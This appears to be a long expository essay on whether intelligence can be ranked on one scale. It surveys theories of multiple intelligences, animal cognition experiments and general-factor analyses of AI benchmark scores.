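A software package could contain a calculator, a translator and a chess program that different teams wrote separately. The three programs share no parts, have no common bottleneck, and were developed without any benefit from work on the others. If their quality varies independently across many such packages, the packages will have no general factor. If some customers run the whole package on much faster computers, a general factor could appear, caused by computing speed. A single neural network that learns all three tasks is different because the tasks might share many parts and learning one might help with another.

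Programs also allow experiments that nobody could do on people. In *How much intelligence is there in artificial intelligence?* (2021), van der Maas, Snoek and Stevenson discuss Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose developers have produced hundreds of thousands of versions. They think it quite probable that tests of openings, endgames and speed chess would show a general factor among the versions, and ask whether it would reflect one source, such as computing speed, or the combined effect of many parts. A researcher could find out by changing one part of the program at a time. Krakauer raises a similar question about language models. Their scores might correlate because the models work in the same way, because they learned from the same text, or because newer models are better at everything.

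The general factor found in people need not be the same as the one found in programs, just as general factors from tests in different countries may differ. If the same cause produced both, researchers might be able to measure it in people and programs alike, as a thermometer can measure the temperature of both air and water. But suppose the human factor is an index of memory, attention and language, while the factor in chess programs is an index of search speed and network size. Researchers could use each factor to rank its own population well, but neither would give them a way to convert points on one scale into points on the other.

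## Theories of several separate intelligences

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the rival explanations of g all try to account for this pattern. Some psychologists think researchers have made too much of it and that humans have several intelligences. If they are right, even humans can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and a single scale that also includes machines is unlikely.

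### Thurstone's primary abilities

Louis Thurstone gave college students a wider range of tests than Spearman had used and arrived at seven separate abilities. Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence* lists them as verbal comprehension, word fluency, facility with numbers, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. Thurstone looked for what he called simple structure, in which each test loads heavily on very few factors and hardly at all on the rest.

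Suppose two vocabulary tests correlate at 0.6, as do two spatial tests, and each vocabulary test correlates with each spatial test at 0.3. A search for simple structure gives a verbal factor and a spatial factor, with each test loading 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) on its own factor and 0 on the other. The two factors must correlate at 0.5 to reproduce the 0.3 correlations, since independent factors would imply no correlation between vocabulary and spatial tests. A general factor can summarise the correlation between the two factors.

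The same scores therefore fit either two related abilities or one general ability with two branches, and Kyllonen notes that later hierarchical models reconciled Spearman with Thurstone in this way. Only nearly independent abilities would be evidence against a general factor. Thurstone also made a general factor harder to detect by testing college students, who vary less in general ability than the whole population.

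### Gardner's eight intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner made a stronger claim of independence in his 1983 book *Frames of Mind*. He started from the variety of things people excel at, such as chess, music, athletics and politics, and looked for the capacities behind them in research on brain damage, child development, evolution and other cultures. *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, a 2011 chapter by Davis, Christodoulou, Seider and Gardner, describes eight "relatively autonomous" intelligences.

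| Intelligence | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Linguistic | Understanding and producing speech and writing |
| Logical-mathematical | Calculations, proofs and abstract problems |
| Spatial | Recognising and manipulating images of objects and spaces |
| Musical | Producing, remembering and making sense of patterns of sound |
| Bodily-kinesthetic | Using the body to make things or solve problems |
| Naturalist | Telling apart kinds of plants, animals and weather |
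| Interpersonal | Understanding other people's moods and intentions |
| Intrapersonal | Understanding one's own moods and intentions |

Gardner thinks schools have traditionally valued and tested only two of his eight intelligences, the linguistic and the logical-mathematical. He holds that everyone has all eight, barring severe brain damage, but in different proportions. He doesn't claim that everyone is gifted at something.

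Gardner judges each candidate for the list by eight criteria:

- Some people, such as prodigies, savants or stroke patients, have the ability at a very different level from their other abilities.
- It has its own basis in the brain.
- It develops in children at its own pace and along its own path.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history.
- It has a core set of mental operations.
- People can express it in symbols, such as writing or musical notation.
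- Laboratory experiments can separate it from other abilities.
- Mental tests support it.

Gardner has rejected humour, which he considers a mixture of logical and interpersonal intelligence, and attention, which isn't about any particular kind of content. He also excluded the ability to recognise faces because cultures don't seem to value it highly, although social life would be very hard without it. The philosopher John White objects that a psychologist with a different background would have chosen different criteria and identified different intelligences. Davis and colleagues defend the criteria as systematic but concede that applying them may involve a "degree of subjectivity". Gardner therefore has much the same problem as anyone who tries to sort tasks into types before weighting them.

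### The test by Visser, Ashton and Vernon

Gardner and his colleague Joseph Walters wrote in 1993 that a significant correlation among the intelligences on appropriate tests would invalidate the claim that they are independent. Klein (1997), in *Multiplying the Problems of Intelligence by Eight*, quotes the passage and judges Gardner's theory by that standard.

Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon published the best-known test of this prediction in 2006. According to *Beyond g*, Visser's thesis on the same question, 200 people took two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences and a separate test of general cognitive ability. The researchers classed linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal intelligence as purely cognitive, and every test of these correlated significantly with general ability. A factor analysis produced a large general factor,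 on which a mathematical reasoning test and a classification task for naturalist intelligence had the highest loadings.

The musical tests, the bodily tests and one of the two intrapersonal tests did not correlate significantly with general ability. In a sample of 200, researchers would almost certainly detect a true correlation of 0.3 but would usually miss one of 0.1, so these abilities may still correlate weakly with g. The evidence on music is mixed, since the ranking of musical talent at the preparatory school Spearman studied correlated at 0.5 or more with every school subject.

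Gardner was therefore largely wrong about the abilities most people call intellectual and closer to right about music and movement. A defender of g could reply that dancing well is a talent, not a form of intelligence. Gardner would call that an arbitrary preference for the skills that schools reward. This disagreement is about which abilities the word "intelligence" covers, so correlations cannot settle it.

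### Whether the tests were the right kind

Gardner's main reply is that most standard tests rely on language and logic whatever they are supposed to measure, so their scores would correlate even if the underlying intelligences were separate. Gardner and Moran (2006), in *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, call for "intelligence-fair" tests, which would assess bodily intelligence through movement and interpersonal intelligence through dealing with people. Gardner and others developed activities of this kind for young children in the 1980s, in a programme called Project Spectrum, but he later decided not to work on tests himself.

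The objection is reasonable for a written test of social skill, which partly measures reading. It is weaker against Visser, who included nonverbal tests for most of the intelligences. Scores on Gardner's preferred kind of task also correlate. Psychologists in Spain gave 294 children aged five to seven activities adapted from Project Spectrum, such as singing, making clay figures and telling stories. Trained observers rated the children on six of the intelligences, and all 15 correlations between the ratings were positive, ranging from 0.12 to 0.35 with an average of 0.23. Age could explain some of this correlation, because seven-year-olds do most things better than five-year-olds. Other researchers using Spectrum tasks have found several overlapping factors and no single general one.

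Klein points out a further problem in two of Gardner's own studies of primary school children. Several pairs of tasks meant to draw on different intelligences correlated strongly, while tasks meant to draw on the same intelligence did not correlate significantly, except for two number tasks.

Many schools use questionnaires in which people rate their own intelligences, but these are a poor substitute for either kind of test. In *What Makes You Think You're so Smart?*, 200 people estimated their own eight abilities and then took two tests of each. Most overestimated themselves in most areas, and their estimates were generally only modestly related to their scores.

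Gardner and Moran also suggest that correlations might show how the intelligences interact. But if low correlations are evidence that the intelligences are separate, and high ones that they interact, no result could count against the theory. Klein presents this as a dilemma. If the intelligences are independent, it is hard to explain how people combine them, as they do in every conversation. If they constantly share information and resources, calling them separate intelligences adds little to saying that one intelligence has parts.

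Davis and colleagues compare the theory to evolution and plate tectonics, which no single experiment could prove or disprove. They do propose testing whether the abilities within each intelligence correlate more strongly with one another than with abilities in other intelligences. This is a fair test of Gardner's categories, but Carroll's hierarchy, with g at the top, predicts the same pattern. The vocabulary tests in the earlier example clearly show this pattern, correlating at 0.6 with one another and 0.3 with the spatial tests, yet they still share a general factor with the spatial tests.

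Experiments in which people do two tasks at once are more useful, because they don't depend on differences between people. If two tasks use separate intelligences, doing them together should not impair performance on either. Klein reports that verbal and spatial tasks disrupt each other only a little. But mathematical tasks interfere with verbal ones, and in beginners, verbal tasks interfere with musical ones. The mind seems to have partly separate systems that share some limited resource, which fits process overlap theory better than eight independent intelligences.

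### Sternberg and practical intelligence

In 1985, Robert Sternberg proposed a theory of three intelligences. Analytical intelligence is roughly what ordinary intelligence tests measure, creative intelligence deals with new situations and ideas, and practical intelligence deals with everyday life. The dispute over his theory is mostly about practical intelligence. Sternberg and Richard Wagner measured it by describing situations at work, asking people to rate possible responses, and comparing their ratings with experts' ratings. They reported that the scores were related to success at work but hardly at all to IQ.

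Research by others also suggests that test performance and everyday competence can differ. In a 1985 study, Terezinha Carraher and colleagues posed as customers of five young street vendors in Brazil. The children got 98% of the sums right while selling but only 37% when they were later given similar sums as bare arithmetic. A formal test can therefore badly underestimate what someone can do, but the result doesn't show that selling uses a different intelligence, since the children had practised one way of calculating far more than the other.

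The psychologist Linda Gottfredson argued in 2003 that the evidence for a separate practical intelligence came from a few studies, often of people of similar ability, such as managers or Yale students. A correlation of 0.5 between practical scores and IQ in the whole population would fall to 0.28 in a group whose IQs vary half as much. In the same year, Nathan Brody reanalysed data from Sternberg's test of the three intelligences and concluded that they overlapped too much to be separate. Sternberg rejected both critiques.

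Sternberg and his colleagues later developed new tests for university applicants with support from the College Board, the organisation behind the SAT admissions test. One task, described in Macmillan's *Theories of Multiple Intelligences*, is to think up a caption for a cartoon. Sternberg's team reported that the new tests improved predictions of students' grades. But a measure of diligence might do the same, so better prediction isn't enough to establish a new intelligence. Job knowledge could also explain the link between practical scores and success at work. Sackett and colleagues found that tests of job knowledge predict performance better than general ability does, and knowing how experts handle situations at work is a kind of job knowledge. To establish a practical intelligence, Sternberg would need to show that people who have it in one job also tend to have it in unrelated parts of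 life.

### Savants and patients with brain damage

The best evidence that abilities are separable comes from people with brain damage. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a patient with epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, yet he scored 112 on an IQ test two years later. The Soviet composer Vissarion Shebalin went on composing after a stroke left him with severe difficulty speaking and understanding speech.

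A single case like Shebalin's is limited evidence, because the lost ability might be more demanding and so the first to fail in a damaged brain. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. Some people lose the ability to recognise familiar tunes after brain damage but can still speak normally. Together with Shebalin's case, these patients are good evidence that language and music depend on partly different systems.

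Savants have one outstanding ability alongside a disability that limits many others. Klein describes an autistic man who could play a piano piece accurately after hearing it once. Macmillan's *Theories of Intelligence* compares intelligence, as commonly understood, to water in a bucket, with bright people having more of it. It presents savants and selective brain damage as challenges to this view.

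However, the strengths and deficits in these cases don't match Gardner's intelligences. Some autistic children read words aloud unusually well but understand little of what they read, so their gift is much narrower than linguistic intelligence. Dyslexia is also narrower, since it often spares listening comprehension. Gerstmann syndrome is too broad for any one category, since it affects arithmetic, telling left from right and recognising one's own fingers. Klein could not find a learning disability that matched any of Gardner's intelligences.

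They also do not contradict the positive manifold. Expensive cars tend to have both better engines and better stereos because manufacturers spend more on both, but removing the stereo does not affect the engine. In people, shared genes, health and schooling could similarly produce correlations between abilities that run on different parts of the brain. Even in the general population, these abilities are only loosely correlated. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, about 9% of people who score above 130 on one (on the IQ scale) score below 100 on the other.

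### Abilities that nothing ties together

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against the linear model by citing Gardner, savants, and poor correlations among human intellectual skills. The claim about correlations is the weakest part of their argument, because the correlations are positive and often substantial. They don't need this claim, because abilities that correlate in people needn't correlate in machines. If a stranger is excellent at algebra, it is reasonable to guess that they also read well, because both abilities developed in one brain and usually in the same schools. But a pocket calculator's skill at arithmetic is no reason to think it can read.

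Savants and patients with brain damage show that people, like simple programs, can have great skill of one kind without the usual level of another. A machine's success or failure in one area therefore doesn't prove how well it will do in others.

But it doesn't follow that a machine's abilities will be unrelated. Shebalin had learned to compose long before his stroke, while his language was intact, so his case shows that a person can keep musical skill without normal language, but not that a person can acquire it that way. Savants are better evidence about acquisition, but their skills are often narrow, and the pianist in Klein's example played the same piece mechanically a day later. Some abilities might also depend on others much more closely than music depends on speech. For instance, it is hard to see how a system could plan a long project well if it couldn't keep track of what it had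 already done.

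## Experiments comparing the intelligence of animal species

Brains differ far more between species than between people, so other animals are a harder test of the linear model than savants are. Psychologists have run learning experiments on animals for more than a century, and the results bear on two questions. One is whether a general factor exists within a species, so that a mouse that learns mazes quickly also tends to learn quickly to tell smells apart. The other is whether species can be ranked, with monkeys, for example, above lemurs.

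A general factor can appear across species even when none exists within each species. Suppose four monkeys and four lemurs take a memory test and a reasoning test. The monkeys score 6 and 6, 6 and 8, 8 and 6, and 8 and 8. The lemurs score 1 and 1, 1 and 3, 3 and 1, and 3 and 3. Memory and reasoning are unrelated within each species, so neither species has a general factor. Yet every monkey beats every lemur on both tests, and across all eight animals the scores correlate at 0.86. The reverse is also possible. People with good memories tend to reason well, but some other species could have better memories than ours and worse reasoning.

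### General factors within a species

The best-known animal evidence comes from Louis Matzel's laboratory. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* describes the laboratory's first experiment, in which Matzel's group gave 56 genetically varied mice five learning tasks in 2003. The mice had to learn which signal predicted a shock, which smell to follow, how to avoid something unpleasant by staying put, how to get through a maze and how to find their way in a pool. Mice that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variance in performance.

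*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that the first principal component of rodents' test scores usually explains 30 to 40% of the variance, close to the 40% it gives for people. But this share depends on the number of tests. If the component explains 38% of the variance in five tests, the average correlation between them is at most 0.225. With ten tests, the average could be as high as 0.31.

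Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, avoided this problem by averaging the correlations themselves. The mean of 555 correlations from animal studies was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they consider relatively weak support for general intelligence. This is consistent with the mouse studies, because five tests that all correlate at 0.185 would give a first component that explains 35% of the variance. At that correlation, an animal that does better than another on one test also does better on a second test about 56% of the time.

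Most samples are also small. The last column of the table shows how large a correlation chance could easily produce between two unrelated tests. (A correlation would exceed this size only one time in 20.)

| Animals | Number tested | First factor's share of variance | Correlation that chance could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice, 2003 | 56 | 38% | 0.26 |
| Mice, 2008 | 241 | 38% | 0.13 |
| Border collies | 68 | 17% | 0.24 |
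| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 48% | 0.36 |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 34% | 0.50 |

If the six tests the robins took were unrelated, the first component would still typically explain about a third of the variance by chance, because there were only 16 birds. The 34% found is therefore weak evidence by itself. The larger mouse study is much better evidence.

Unreliable tests have the opposite effect, making correlations look weaker than they are. If animals' scores on each test correlated at only 0.5 with their scores on a repeat of it, Spearman's correction would raise a correlation of 0.185 to 0.37. Researchers often don't know how reliable animal tests are. The 2024 paper *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* suggests that inconsistent performance from year to year may explain why song sparrows are an exception among birds, with two factors instead of one.

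Newer work is mixed: the pigeon study supports a general factor, while Aellen and colleagues (2021) found no evidence of one in a species of fish. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) reports a common factor in dogs but treats it as only a statistical construct until further tests validate it. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022), a study of wild birds, points out that several tests might correlate simply because they all require associative learning. The birds that did better overall also raised fewer chicks that left the nest, so a high score needn't mean success in the wild.

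In a commentary on Burkart's review, the psychologist Franck Ramus applies Thomson's sampling argument to animals. He argues that shared genes could produce a general factor without any general ability. Burkart and colleagues think the rodent factor reflects something more like intelligence, because mice with higher scores on it also do better on tests of selective attention and reasoning, and running speed, balance and fearfulness don't explain the factor. As of 2017, nobody had made the equivalent checks within a primate species.

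### Ranking the primates

In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined published experiments on 24 groups of primates. The experiments used nine kinds of problem, including using tools, reaching food by an indirect route and reversal learning, in which an animal learns which of two objects earns a reward and must then switch to the other. According to Burkart and colleagues, a single general score for each group correctly predicted 85% of the rankings in the experiments. The great apes scored highest, and groups with larger brains generally scored higher than those with smaller brains.

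Simon Reader and Kevin Laland instead counted reports of clever behaviour in the scientific literature. In 2002 they found that primates with more reports of innovation also had more reports of tool use and of learning from others. In 2011 Reader and colleagues added deception and the extraction of hidden food, such as nuts in shells. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance across 62 species and correlated with Deaner's laboratory score. This agreement between two very different methods is the best evidence that at least some species can be ranked by intelligence.

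The counts also have weaknesses. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* notes that chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchin monkeys account for 96% of recorded tool use in primates, although they still stand out after correcting for how much scientists have studied them. David Shuker and colleagues, also commenting on Burkart's review, object that this correction ignores group size. An observer watching 40 monkeys will see more of every behaviour than one watching five, which would make all the counts correlate. Shuker and colleagues add that primates with sharp depth perception and nimble hands could do well at many laboratory tasks without being better at reasoning.

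Studies of individual animals from several species have not reproduced the primate ranking. In *A Modular Mind*, data from 99 primates of seven species on 17 tasks did not support a general factor within or between species. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are noisier than species averages, and that the species, four of them great apes, may have been too similar. Both explanations are plausible, and they imply that the ranking is too coarse to separate chimpanzees from gorillas, though it can separate apes from lemurs.

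### Self-control in 36 species

*The comparative science of “self-control”* describes a 2014 study in which Evan MacLean and colleagues gave the same two tests to 567 animals of 36 species. In the first test, an animal repeatedly found food in one place, then watched the experimenter move it and had to search the new place. In the second, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal had to use the open end again without first reaching straight for the food.

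Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and social group size was a poor one. The results also fit the ranking of primates by Deaner's general score. Where the two datasets overlap, Burkart and colleagues found that differences in self-control accounted for about two thirds of the variance in that score.

But the pattern seems to hold only in some animals. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, a 2025 reanalysis of MacLean's data, reports that brain size predicted performance in monkeys and apes but not in other mammals. In the test where food was moved, only monkeys and apes searched the right place more often than chance. That comparison included only three bird species, so it is weak evidence about birds.

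Crows and their relatives are a clearer exception. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds did as well as great apes on the cylinder test, despite having much smaller brains. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a small songbird also did well. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that larger-brained birds still did better than smaller-brained ones. Brain size may therefore help rank species within birds or within primates without giving a common scale for both. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a 2025 review, calls the general claim that brain size predicts mental ability highly controversial.

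The cylinder test also measures very little of what people mean by self-control. An animal only has to hold back a movement that wouldn't have worked anyway, which is much easier than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

### Children, apes and ravens

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as following a reward as its container moved. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating and working out what someone intended. Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than the orangutans. On the social tasks, the children did much better than both apes.

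Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that humans just have more general intelligence than apes, because a general advantage should have appeared in both kinds of task. But they compared the chimpanzees with two-year-old children. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, and human ten-year-olds would have done far better on the physical tasks. The result shows that humans develop social skills early relative to physical ones, but not that adult humans and chimpanzees understand objects equally well.

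The social tasks may also have favoured the children. The primatologist Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the children dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes had to read a human's signals. An experimenter could avoid this by using ape demonstrators for the apes, but the two groups would then be taking different tests.

The study of ravens gave the birds a similar set of tasks and found that their overall performance was close to that of great apes. Ravens and apes last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, so they may solve the problems in different ways even though their scores are similar.

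### Ayumu and the students

A chimpanzee named Ayumu became famous for apparently beating people at a memory test. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, at Kyoto University, showed him numerals scattered across a touchscreen. White squares then covered the numerals, and he had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When five numerals stayed visible for 0.65 seconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80% of the trials right. At 0.21 seconds, which leaves almost no time to move the eyes around the screen, Ayumu still got about 80% right, while the students got about 40%.

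Unlike the students, Ayumu had practised the task extensively. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns let two people practise it, and their accuracy rose to Ayumu's level. The following year Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students, and both outperformed him. These results refute the claim that humans can't match Ayumu, but two people per study are far too few to establish which species is better on average. Ayumu was also exceptional among the chimpanzees tested, and his mother, Ai, did worse.

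Equal practice is hard to define, because matching the number of trials doesn't equalise earlier experience with the skills the task requires. A student who has practised the task for an hour has also been reading numerals for most of their life, whereas Ayumu had to learn their order from scratch in the laboratory. Comparing how efficiently two species learn, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires, means counting both the practice and the earlier experience.

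### Why a capable animal might fail

A species can look less intelligent than it is for many reasons besides lack of practice. It may be less hungry than another species, see the display less clearly or find the apparatus harder to operate. Experimenters can't remove these differences by treating every animal alike, because the same reward may be worth more to one species than to another. Macphail (1987) argues in *The comparative psychology of intelligence* that it makes no sense even to ask whether two species are equally hungry.

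In one experiment Macphail discusses, pigeons did much worse than rats in a radial maze, where an animal collects food from several arms and has to remember which ones it has already visited. The experimenters blamed the pigeons' poor memory for places. In 1985 William Roberts and Nelly Van Veldhuizen made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the rats had. Similarly, mice have more trouble than rats finding a hidden platform in a pool, but *Rodent models in neuroscience research* reports that the difference disappears in a dry maze. Rats often live near water and swim well, while mice avoid water.

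Researchers can look for such causes by varying the conditions, a method the psychologist Jeff Bitterman called systematic variation. If one species fails at every level of hunger while another succeeds at every level, hunger probably doesn't explain the difference. The experimenter then has to do the same for the type of reward, the display and the response, which takes so long that few researchers do it. Reversal learning partly avoids the problem, because an animal must show that it can see the objects and wants the reward before the reversals begin.

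After surveying the experiments on vertebrates, Macphail concluded that none had established a difference in intelligence between any two non-human species. He proposed that researchers should therefore assume no such difference exists, in degree or in kind. On this view, fish, pigeons and chimpanzees would all share a general ability to learn which events go together, which is useful everywhere because every environment contains causes and effects. Humans would be the only exception, because of their inborn capacity for language.

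Rats and goldfish responded differently when experimenters reduced their rewards, but Macphail concluded that this was no basis for ranking rats above fish. When a rat's reward was cut from 256 food pellets to 16, it ran more slowly than rats that had always received 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to four didn't slow down, and Bitterman inferred that they couldn't form expectations. But rats don't show the effect either when the reward is sugar water in a runway, and in later experiments goldfish learned to associate one stimulus with another.

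Macphail's hypothesis is useful because it encourages researchers to look for better evidence, but a survey that finds no proven differences doesn't prove there are none. The hypothesis is also very hard to refute, because a critic can always suggest another condition that nobody has varied. It also depends on what Macphail counts as intelligence. If two birds differ only in that one can learn songs, he considers them equally intelligent, because song learning doesn't help with other problems. The later primate studies are more direct evidence against his hypothesis. If the differences came from quirks of the apparatus in each experiment, the rankings of species would vary from one experiment to the next, but Deaner's rankings mostly agreed. Some of that agreement could still be explained by better eyesight and dexterity helping the same species across experiments.

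### A tree with no top

In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell made a different argument against ranking species. They criticized comparative psychologists for still writing of a scale that ascends from fish through reptiles and rats to monkeys, an idea inherited from the great chain of being. Evolution produced a branching tree, with all living species at the tips of its branches. Rats did not descend from goldfish, nor humans from chimpanzees. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about six million years ago, and both have evolved since.

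A row of living species therefore can't show the steps by which intelligence evolved. Some species could still be more intelligent than others, just as giraffes are taller than mice even though both are at the tips of the evolutionary tree. The argument doesn't refute Bostrom's line from mouse to chimpanzee to human if the line refers only to ability, but the picture of evolution as a climb would then not support it.

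Gary Greenberg defends a modified version of the scale, in which evolution tends to produce more complex levels of organisation in separate lineages. Macphail allows that this could happen. If intelligence always developed by adding the same devices in the same order, a species with more of them would be further along the scale. But researchers would have to establish that minds evolved this way by working out how each species solves problems, because two species could reach the same score in different ways.

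### Comparisons with a definite answer

Comparisons between species are safest when limited to a specific task and conditions. For example, when sequences were shown for 0.21 seconds, the chimpanzee Ayumu recalled more of them than unpractised students did, which is true regardless of one's view of chimpanzee intelligence.

Comparisons between close relatives can support somewhat broader conclusions, because the animals have similar bodies and senses. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested Sumatran and Bornean orangutans living in similar zoo conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems. They were also more cautious and handled objects less roughly, so temperament might explain part of the difference.

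Comparing distant species by an overall score requires measurement invariance, meaning that the tests measure the same abilities in the same way in each species. The evidence for this is poor even between chimpanzees and children. When Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2010, they found two factors in the chimpanzees and three in the children. Physical and social tasks shared a factor in the chimpanzees but had separate ones in the children. William Hopkins and colleagues later found a general factor in 99 chimpanzees using a similar set of tasks, so the structure partly depends on the method of analysis. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* identifies a related problem with item response theory, which estimates ability relative to the population that supplied the data. Scores from two populations therefore aren't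 properly comparable, even if both took the same tests.

One species can dominate another, solving every problem the other can and more, even if no common factor underlies their abilities. Macphail accepts that it would then be reasonable to call the first species more intelligent. Apes may roughly dominate lemurs in this way on the problems in Deaner's list. But Robert Sternberg, commenting on Burkart's review, objects that such lists reflect human ideas of cleverness and leave out what the animals need to do to survive. Apes would not dominate seed-storing birds, for instance, if the list included finding thousands of hidden seeds.

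## Whether AI models differ along one dimension

Researchers can study AI models the way psychologists study people and mice, by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and the correlations are even stronger than those among people's test scores. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether the resulting scale can measure how far one model is ahead of another.

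### A general factor in benchmark scores

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of common sense, mathematics, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share their work, and removed near-copies. All 66 correlations between tests were positive. They averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. The researchers had expected four smaller factors like those in Carroll's hierarchy but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

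Some of the difference between models and people comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, which makes their scores very reliable. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was only 0.63. The battery also had no spatial puzzles, and similar tests correlate more strongly than varied ones. But even the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. Ilić and Gignac also dropped some questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test, a mild form of the selection that makes commercial intelligence tests look more consistent.

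*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor in newer models, with all ten benchmarks loading above 0.76 on it. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports one dominant component for tasks that models carry out with software tools, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports one for cybersecurity, though both results come from very few models.

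| | Models | Tests | Variance on the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8 | 54 | 74% |

The research group Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that the better of two models on one benchmark is also better on the other about 75% of the time. For two people taking two mental tests, the figure is about two thirds. Epoch AI's figures are rough because it included any pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common, and two unrelated rankings of five models correlate at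 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

### Ability or achievement

Ilić and Gignac used the term "artificial general ability" and suggested that their factor might reflect achievement more than intelligence. A test of intelligence needs unfamiliar problems, and language models learn from so much text that few written problems are clearly new to them. In people, reasoning about unfamiliar problems is usually among the abilities most closely related to g, but the battery had no good test of it. A set of questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics had the highest loading, 0.96.

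In 2011, after IBM's Watson program beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that experts write new IQ tests for computers. In the first round, programmers could add data and methods to suit the test. In the second, the computer would have to rely on what it already had, and only success in that round would count as intelligence. Detterman's second round and Chollet's private puzzles are both meant to stop developers from building in the skills for a test in advance.

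Even if the factor is called achievement, it can still be useful for ranking models. In children, general achievement at school and general ability correlate at about 0.8. Children of the same age in the same country have had roughly similar schooling, so those who know more have usually learned faster. But a model might know more just because its developer spent more on training it.

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients. The models had to solve abstract pattern puzzles, search boxes without reopening empty ones, and sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, so the general factor extends to at least some tests unlike those benchmarks. The exception was the picture version of the pattern puzzles, which correlated with that average at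 only 0.09. With ten models at most, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so a larger study is needed to tell whether this exception is real.

### Correlations without a common ability

Krakauer gives several reasons why benchmark scores could correlate even if models had no general ability. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so in a sample that spans several years, newer models tend to score higher than older ones across benchmarks. This makes the scores correlate, just as two unrelated abilities did in the earlier example when monkeys and lemurs were grouped together. Models also learn from much of the same internet text, and text that helps with history questions may come in the same collection as text that helps with law.

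Benchmarks and models also influence each other. Designers want benchmarks that separate the best current models, so they avoid tasks that every model can do or that none can. Developers then work to raise their models' scores on the best-known benchmarks. It is as if a school rewrote its exams every few months to distinguish between its current pupils, while the pupils studied for those exams.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a high general score would predict success on a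 task that nobody has trained for only in the deep world.

### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer tried to separate the general factor from the effect of time. Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark to predict a model's score from its release date, and analysed only how far each score was above or below the line. The component's share fell to 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71.

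Models that were better than expected for their release date at one thing tended to be better than expected at the others. Steady progress over time therefore can't be the whole explanation, but several others remain. Benchmark scores usually rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and adjusting for a straight-line trend doesn't fully remove that pattern. A company may also release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one will usually be better at everything.

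Krakauer also divided the models by period, using four of the benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

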